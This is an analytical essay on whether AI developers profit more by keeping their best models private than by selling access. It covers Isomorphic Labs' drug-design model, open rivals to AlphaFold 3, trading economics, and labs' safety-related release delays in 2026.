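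No Isomorphic drug had reached human trials by mid-November 2026. When it announced the $5 billion, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results", from before any tests in people, but gave no data. It did not name its first candidate or say when it would give a drug to a patient. According to Dubach, it was aiming for its first clinical candidates in late 2026. The news-summary site AiSeek says in *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) that the original goal was the end of 2025. Delays are normal in this industry, but after five years Isomorphic's income from drugs consists mainly of payments for work that may never produce a drug.

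### How quickly outsiders rebuilt AlphaFold 3

Companies that wanted AlphaFold 3 for commercial work soon had substitutes. Before the end of 2024, the startup Chai Discovery had released Chai-1, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had released Boltz-1. The Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance had similar models by that November, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*.

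This was possible without DeepMind's weights because the Nature paper explained how AlphaFold 3 worked, and the main collection of experimentally measured protein structures is free for anyone to use, including companies.

Matching AlphaFold 3's accuracy took longer. In February 2026, ByteDance claimed that its Protenix-v1 was the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests when both had training data from the same period, a similar size and the same computing budget for each prediction. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) adds that Protenix's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. AlphaFold 3's restrictions therefore protected Isomorphic from rough copies for less than eight months, and from a copy that ByteDance claimed was better for about 21 months.

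In July 2026 IsoDDE itself gained an Apache-licensed competitor called OpenDDE. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (OpenDDE Project, 2026), the developers' own paper, tested several models on 164 newly published structures of antibodies attached to their targets. A prediction counted as a success if it got the contact between the two molecules at least roughly right.

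| Open model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenDDE | 66.4% |
| ESMFold2 | 51.0% |
| Protenix-v1 | 50.0% |
| Boltz-1 | 25.0% |
| OpenFold3 | 21.9% |
| Chai-1 | 16.7% |

The older copies did poorly, which is consistent with Isomorphic's own figures. Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality antibody predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, which implies that AlphaFold 3 made more than eight times as many as Boltz-2. An open copy can be close to the original on average but much worse at the task a particular buyer cares about.

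OpenDDE claims in its abstract to match IsoDDE's accuracy but later mentions a remaining gap. The later description is safer, because the developers compiled this test themselves and could not run IsoDDE, so they compared their model with Isomorphic's published results. OpenDDE also does not yet predict how strongly a drug binds, which is one of IsoDDE's main selling points. Even so, it came close to IsoDDE on antibodies within five months of a report that disclosed almost nothing about the method. Much of the improvement came from scale. OpenDDE's largest component is three times as wide as AlphaFold 3's and takes about nine times as much computing.

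DeepMind's earlier openness also helped. Depending on the stage of training, 4–6% of OpenDDE's examples were protein structures from AlphaFold's free database. AlphaFold 3's terms forbid using its output in this way, but the older predictions are free to use.

Companies can run the copies privately, so it is hard to tell how many use them. Nvidia adapted Boltz to handle larger groups of molecules, and its paper on the method, *Fold-CP* (2026), thanks three drug-discovery companies, Rezo Therapeutics, Proxima and Earendil Labs, for scientific validation and feedback. This shows commercial interest, but not that any of the three used the method to choose a drug candidate.

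### Who gained from each version

AlphaFold 2 probably helped the most people, and they paid nothing for it. Its value to drug research can't be calculated, because scientists can check structures in a free database without generating any sales. DeepMind gained in other ways. Its founder Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on protein structures. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic, whose announcements almost always mention AlphaFold. Giving the model away was excellent advertising for the business that followed, whether or not DeepMind intended it.

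Academics got a better tool in AlphaFold 3, but drug companies could benefit from it only by hiring Isomorphic. The restriction also created demand for copies of the model that companies could use freely. As those copies improved, the restriction became less commercially valuable to Isomorphic.

Any gains from IsoDDE will go to Isomorphic's partners and shareholders. Alphabet is still a large investor, and the British government bought a stake through its Sovereign AI fund, partly so that new medicines would be developed in Britain. Rival researchers learned only that such results were possible. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, called the results "a new baseline to match — but also to pass".

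Drug companies have kept signing contracts despite the copies. Novartis extended its agreement after Chai-1 and Boltz-1 came out, and Merck signed four months after OpenDDE was released. The companies evidently think Isomorphic offers something that a free model does not, though that may be its chemists and computing power as much as IsoDDE.

If Isomorphic had published IsoDDE's weights in February 2026, Merck could have run the model on its own data. Merck would have saved $100 million a year in royalties on a drug with $1 billion in yearly sales. Patients would probably not have paid less for that drug, because a patent owner can charge the same price however little it spent finding the molecule. They would have gained if companies had found more drugs or found them sooner. University groups working on diseases that attract little investment would also have had a better tool.

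Isomorphic would have lost much of its bargaining power with partners, but it could still have patented the molecules it designed and sold its chemists' skills. It is more doubtful that investors would have put up $5 billion nine months later.

### Why language models may turn out differently

Patents are the most important difference between drug discovery and work such as customer service or writing software. A company that finds a drug with a free model can still patent it and stop others from selling it for years. Software and customer service produced with a free language model usually have no such protection, so competitors can soon offer the same thing. Open weights are therefore more likely to lower the final price of customer service than of medicine.

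Protein models are also cheap to copy. Protenix-v1 has 368 million weights, while Llama 3.1 405B has more than a thousand times as many. Most of OpenDDE's training ran on 400 processors, which a small company can rent. The speed of these copies is therefore weak evidence of how fast outsiders could rebuild a leading language model from a published description.

Clinical trials take years, so the returns from Isomorphic's strategy will not be known until well into the 2030s. According to Dubach, US regulators had not approved any drug discovered with AI by February 2026. A developer that used a language model in-house to write software or trade shares would learn much sooner whether it was making money. Isomorphic is a useful example of how to write the contracts, but it is not yet evidence that keeping a model private earns more than selling access.

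Finally, good laboratory data are scarce, and drug companies own a lot of them. Merck is supplying some to Isomorphic, which also builds versions of IsoDDE with different data for partners. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that nobody outside Isomorphic knows how much private data contributed to IsoDDE's results. If it contributed a lot, Isomorphic's lead could last, and drug companies could demand a larger share for supplying more. Corso doubts that private data were essential, because his own team was still making progress with public data. OpenDDE's antibody results support him, since its developers also trained it on public data. Predicting how strongly a drug binds is a harder test of his view, because companies keep many binding measurements private.

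## The argument that labs will keep their best models for themselves

Isomorphic keeps its drug-design model private and sells the molecules it designs. Some writers expect the labs behind the leading language models to do something similar. A lab would stop selling access to its best model and use it to trade shares, find drugs or write software that nobody else could match. In the $100 example, that change raised the developer's share from $8 to $93 and cut the employer's from $70 to $5.

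### The argument in steps

The fullest version comes from Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*. Abramovitch, a former quantitative trader, starts from the labs' need to become profitable. A lab that cuts its research will fall behind. Raising prices is also difficult, because customers can switch and developers of open models catch up within 6 to 12 months, partly through distillation. The argument then runs as follows:

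1. Competition limits the price of access to a model, however much the model is worth to the buyer.
2. Some advantages lose value as more firms hold them.
3. A lab that uses its model itself does not have to share the gain with a customer.
4. The lab should therefore sell results or products and withhold the model.

The first step of the argument fits 2026 poorly. Abramovitch doubted that any lab could charge a premium for long, but wrote five months before Anthropic's prospectus showed a gross margin of 85%. *Unit economics vs the singularity*, a more careful essay on the same problem, predicts that labs will compete on price if progress slows, because no lab would then have a better model than its rivals.

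Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, argues in *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that whether a lab should sell access to its best model depends on the size of its lead. Kantrowitz says that one or two labs far ahead of everyone else should sell access at a high markup. If several labs are level, the profit is in products built on the models. Kantrowitz thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have a narrow lead, and a lab in that position may do best to keep its newest model and use it to build products that competitors cannot.

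A lab with a narrow lead has little time to build a product before competitors catch up. The product could still be profitable if customers stay after the lead is gone, for example because they have connected it to their own records. But a lab can often win and keep such customers without withholding the model. Anthropic built Claude Code into a business larger than Cursor while selling Cursor the same models.

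A third version of the argument concerns research. Delaney and Acharya argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that a lab whose model can speed up AI research has little reason to let competitors use it. They mention a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data and reserved for its own engineers. That example is weak, since a model trained on Google's private code would be risky to sell and of limited use to anyone else. The general point is stronger, because faster research gives the lab a better next model, which it can then sell.

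### Why a trading advantage shrinks

In trading, an "edge" is a way of making money that others lack. Abramovitch claims that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm alone could earn V, n firms would together earn V/n, or V/n² each.

In a reply to readers, Abramovitch gives the example of a trader who notices that bitcoin costs 1% more on one exchange than on another. If $100 million a year changes hands at that difference, the trader makes $1 million. A second trader who spots it will compete for the same deals and may narrow the difference to 0.5%. The two then make $500,000 between them, or $250,000 each. By the formula, ten traders would make $100,000 in total and $10,000 each.

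A lab that sold the method to all ten could therefore collect at most $100,000, a tenth of what it could make by trading alone. The other $900,000 would stay with the ordinary buyers and sellers on the two exchanges, through better prices. If the lab published the method, those buyers and sellers would keep nearly all of the $1 million.

However, the lab could sell the method to one trader and promise not to sell it to anyone else. That trader would pay up to $1 million, less its costs and enough profit to make the deal worthwhile. The example shows that exclusivity is valuable, but not that the lab has to do the trading.

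Most uses of the models labs sell, unlike trading, remain valuable when competitors have the same tools. Klarna's customer service assistant answers just as many questions after a competitor gets one. Competition may pass the savings on to shoppers, but it doesn't eliminate them. Programming, which brings labs much of their revenue, is more like customer service. Drug discovery is closer to trading, because the second company to find a molecule usually cannot patent it.

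### How much trading a lab would have to win

Trading is a large market. Abramovitch puts the industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, with as much as $50 billion going to a single firm. The industry total is about three times Anthropic's revenue, which was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

A lab gains from keeping a model to trade with only if the trading profit exceeds the profit it loses on sales. If Anthropic's 85% margin held in the third quarter, its sales were bringing in about $58 billion a year after the cost of serving customers. Suppose that half of any trading revenue goes to staff, computing, exchange fees and other costs, and that the lab needs three months to test each new model before trading with it. A lab with a six-month lead then loses sales for six months but trades with an advantage for only three, while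 a lab with a twelve-month lead loses sales for twelve months and trades with an advantage for nine.

| Share of sales lost by withholding | Profit lost, at an annual rate | Share of trading revenue needed, 6-month lead | Share needed, 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.8 billion | 12% | 8% |
| 20% | $11.6 billion | 23% | 15% |
| 60% | $34.7 billion | 69% | 46% |
| 100% | $57.8 billion | More than all of it | 77% |

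To make up for losing a fifth of its sales, a lab with a six-month lead would have to become almost as big as the largest trading firm immediately. If it stopped selling models altogether, it could not make up the loss in six months even by taking over the whole trading industry.

Abramovitch expects far less than this. He thinks a leading lab could set up a trading business in under a year and make "$1B or more" after all expenses. That would replace the profit on less than 2% of Anthropic's sales. Trading might be a good business to add, but it is hardly a reason to give up the existing one.

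The table also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a better language model would help with only part of the industry's revenue. Some of that revenue depends on fast connections, large amounts of capital and long relationships with clients. If a lab could use its model to compete for a quarter of the $200 billion, then with a twelve-month lead and a 10% loss of sales, it would need to capture 31% of that quarter.

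AI might make new kinds of trading possible. Abramovitch imagines 100 neglected markets in Chile that trade $10,000 a day and are too small to justify a human trader's time. If each market traded that much and a model earned 1% of the combined volume, the lab would make $10,000 a day, or about $2.5 million a year. The lab would need more than 2,000 such groups of markets to replace a tenth of Anthropic's sales.

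A lab could also use one model in several industries at once. It would then collect gains from each industry but lose the sales of access to the model only once. This is the best counterargument to the table, but it requires the lab to succeed in several unfamiliar businesses at the same time.

### What labs lack, and what they could hire

A model cannot trade or sell medicines on its own. A trading firm needs regulatory approval, access to exchanges and capital to cover its positions. A drug company has to run years of trials, which Isomorphic mostly leaves to its partners. One reader of Abramovitch's essay argued that AI lab executives have few of the skills needed to run a pharmaceutical business. The reader expected labs to move first into software, which they already know.

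Abramovitch replied that labs can hire the people they need for trading. He guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic already employ more former quantitative traders than any trading firm has now. This sounds exaggerated, but the labs clearly could recruit enough people to start trading.

Losing customers' trust would be harder to fix. A trading firm that uses Claude for research sends Anthropic information about what it is working on. If Anthropic also traded, the firm would worry about helping a competitor, even under a contract that forbids Anthropic to train on the firm's data. Anthropic could then lose some of its existing customers in finance, whichever model it kept for itself.

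Another reader asked why shopping-centre owners lease space to shops instead of running the shops themselves. A building owner is good at managing buildings, and a clothes retailer is good at selling clothes. Abramovitch accepted that specialisation matters but answered that most shops earn low margins or serve small markets, so the landlord gives up little by not running them. A trading edge, by contrast, may be worth far more than the rent.

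The comparison still works for most of a lab's customers, because a lab has no special talent for running a bank or a payments company. Abramovitch also overlooks a compromise used in many shopping centres, where the landlord charges a percentage of a shop's sales on top of a basic rent. This lets the landlord share in a tenant's success without running the shop. OpenAI's plan to charge for outcomes would work similarly.

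### A rival can sell instead

A lab that withholds its model keeps it scarce only if nobody else sells one as good. Suppose three labs have equally good models, each could make $2 billion a year by using its own in-house, and customers would pay $30 billion a year for access. The first lab to sell collects that money until the others follow. If the labs expected competition to drive the price of access down to cost, all three might prefer that nobody sell, but each would be tempted to go first.

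Kantrowitz counts five to seven labs that may end up at the top, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, which can afford to sell models for little profit. This competition lowers the price of access and also makes it harder for a lab to keep a model scarce.

A lab that withholds its model can also lose its ability to pay for computing. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, recorded in August 2026, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said that a megawatt of computing costs $10–15 million a year and that Anthropic could earn as much as $50 million from it. This margin lets Anthropic outbid other companies for chips. If Anthropic holds back its best models, competitors' models become attractive again, so it earns less per megawatt and can't offer suppliers as much.

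### Computing used in-house cannot be sold

When computing is scarce, a lab that uses a megawatt for itself gives up the revenue it could have earned by selling tokens. At Patel's figures and a computing cost of $12.5 million per megawatt, selling tokens leaves about $37.5 million per megawatt before other expenses. A trading business that made $1 billion after paying for its computing would earn more than selling tokens only if it used less than about 27 megawatts.

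That may well be enough. Reading company announcements takes few tokens compared with writing software, and the profit depends on how much money the lab trades, not how much the model reads. So the computing used for trading is a weaker objection than the lost sales in the table.

The argument matters much more for research. Patel estimates that labs have used about 60% of their computing for research and development and 40% for serving customers. Anthropic's accounts suggest a larger research share, since serving customers took only about a quarter of its computing bill in the first half of 2026. Patel expects labs to keep moving computing towards research, even though they could earn more than before from each megawatt used to serve customers.

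He believes this was already happening over the summer, because Anthropic kept adding computing capacity while its monthly revenue gains levelled off. The third-quarter fall in Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing is consistent with that, but expensive short-term contracts and weaker demand for Claude would have had the same effect.

A lab that restricts a model can also use its chips for other work. In August 2026, OpenAI limited research on its unreleased Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, which went to research and not to customers.

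### Selling the second-best model

A lab can sell weaker models and keep its best one for itself. Abramovitch suggests this himself, adding that labs might sell versions without the abilities most useful for trading. *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, from the newsletter Interconnects, likewise forecasts that labs will release their best models through APIs later than they do now.

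How much a lab would lose in sales by keeping its best model for itself depends on how its second-best model compares with what rivals sell. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a year's progress multiplies a model's share of use by about 15, so offering a model that is six months older would cut the lab's share relative to its rivals' by a factor of almost four. A lab with half of the market would drop to about a fifth, losing 60% of its sales. The estimates come from a marketplace where customers switch easily, so large companies would probably leave more slowly.

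A lab loses much less by keeping its best model for itself if its second-best model is still as good as anyone else's. Anthropic sold Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for nine weeks, and its revenue still more than doubled that quarter. A lab that is a year ahead could hold back six months of progress and still sell the best model on the market, but if it were only four or five months ahead, the models it sells would fall behind its competitors'.

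A lab that withholds its best model loses sales, but it also prevents competitors from distilling that model, which might protect the price of everything else the lab sells.

### How much labs use their own models

Labs use AI heavily in their own work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the median user in its research department generated 56 times as many tokens as in November 2025. Customer support staff generated 32 times as many and lawyers 13 times as many. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at API prices. This had risen to $2,400 by October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a figure consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached about $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*,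 2026).

The heaviest 5% of Anthropic's business users cost their employers about $18,000 a year in AI use, or roughly $70 per working day. The median OpenAI researcher used more than 30 times as much. A lab pays only the cost of running the model, so its staff can use AI for jobs that would not be worth the list price to a customer.

However, these figures do not show that OpenAI is withholding anything. Codex, the tool behind most of this work, is sold to the public, and the reported totals do not separate released models from unreleased ones. Willison guessed that a sharp rise in late July came from researchers getting access to Astra. If so, researchers wanted several times as much AI once they had the better model. But Patel said in August that few people at OpenAI could use Astra, so the rise may have had another cause.

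The agents also still need a lot of help. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks on the systems that serve models. At this level, the models are useful to a lab's researchers but can't yet run its research on their own. The case for secrecy would be strongest if they could.

The most visible results from unreleased models have been in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes an internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question. The labs announced these results instead of profiting from them privately. The results are good advertising for models that customers will be able to buy later, and OpenAI generally presents its in-house research as a way to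 improve its products.

### Trading rumours and purchases

The evidence that labs run businesses in other industries is weaker. Abramovitch mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, uses its own models for trading. When asked for a source, he linked to a post on X and said he had heard the story many times. That does not make the story reliable, and SSI, a private company, publishes no accounts to check it against.

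Anthropic is unlikely to have a large trading business, because usage fees and subscriptions brought in nearly all of its revenue in the first half of 2026. As a listed company, it would have to report substantial trading profits if it began to make them.

Abramovitch cites only one clear purchase, Anthropic's acquisition of Coefficient Bio, which could help Anthropic discover drugs. It could equally help Anthropic sell Claude to drug companies, so it is weak evidence about which models Anthropic will withhold. The labs' installation companies and coding tools fit Kantrowitz's prediction that labs will sell more products, but so far the labs have sold those products alongside access to the models.

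OpenAI has also chosen to sell traders something they particularly value. It offered early access to Ultrafast, a much faster way of running GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers including the trading firm Jane Street, while testing it with its own developers. Patel called Jane Street's contract exclusive, but OpenAI describes an initial group of companies in several industries.

Patel also said that Jane Street makes far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic earns in profit from selling them. He gave no figures, and Jane Street sponsors the podcast. If he is right, labs have more money to gain, and part of Abramovitch's argument holds. But a lab could pursue that gain by charging Jane Street more instead of keeping its best models for itself.

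### Safety delays and commercial withholding

A lab that delays a model's release for safety should start selling it once it thinks the danger is under control. Whether it does so is the clearest way to tell a safety delay from commercial withholding.

| Model, in 2026 | What the lab did | Reason it gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Sold it only to selected organisations | Risk of cyberattacks | General sale of a similar model with safeguards after nine weeks |
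| OpenAI's Astra, August | Slowed its release | Possible critical cyber abilities | General release in September, with the strongest cyber abilities restricted |
| Anthropic's Model 2, August | Used it heavily in-house | Exploratory research version | No release planned |
| Stronger models at both labs, November | Held them back | Difficulty controlling them | Still under debate |

OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release the model broadly, with its strongest cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Only weeks before the announcement, Patel had used Astra as an example of labs not releasing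 their best models.

Anthropic's Model 2 comes closest to being a model kept for in-house use. Staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it regularly trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell. Patel reported a widespread belief that Model 2 was really the next version of Mythos, but he offered no evidence.

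Even if that belief is right, Anthropic was not withholding a huge advantage from its customers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's assessment that Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been over Opus 4.6. Anthropic also released new versions of Fable and Mythos a few weeks later.

Abramovitch claims that labs are keeping models in-house for longer than safety testing requires, but he gives no dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing the model's main training run in August 2022. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for 15 weeks before the public could buy Fable. The second period is shorter, but the two start at different stages of development, so comparing them cannot show whether delays are getting shorter or longer.

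The gap may have widened in another way by November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said both labs had far more powerful models than those on sale. Many employees no longer believed the labs could release the more powerful models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training new ones.

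The anonymous sources gave safety as their reason for holding back. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. They expected profit to push the lab towards release, so they evidently did not think that keeping the model secret was more profitable. An Anthropic spokesperson also rejected the idea that in-house use solves the problem: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

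Kantrowitz raised the possibility in his newsletter that labs would withhold models for commercial advantage, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had disavowed the idea in an interview that week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," Altman said, calling concentrated power over AI terrifying. The promise is easy to make, and OpenAI could drop it, as it dropped its early practice of publishing weights. Its release of Astra a few weeks later is better evidence that it won't keep its best models for itself.

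Safety concerns could still lead labs to keep their best models for themselves, as Kantrowitz predicts they will for commercial reasons. Some people told Mills that the best models should stay inside the labs and that outsiders should get products for business, science and mathematics instead. A lab that did this for safety would also have exclusive use of its best model and could charge for each result. Application builders would be unable to build on that model, and employers would have to buy finished work from the lab or use a weaker model.
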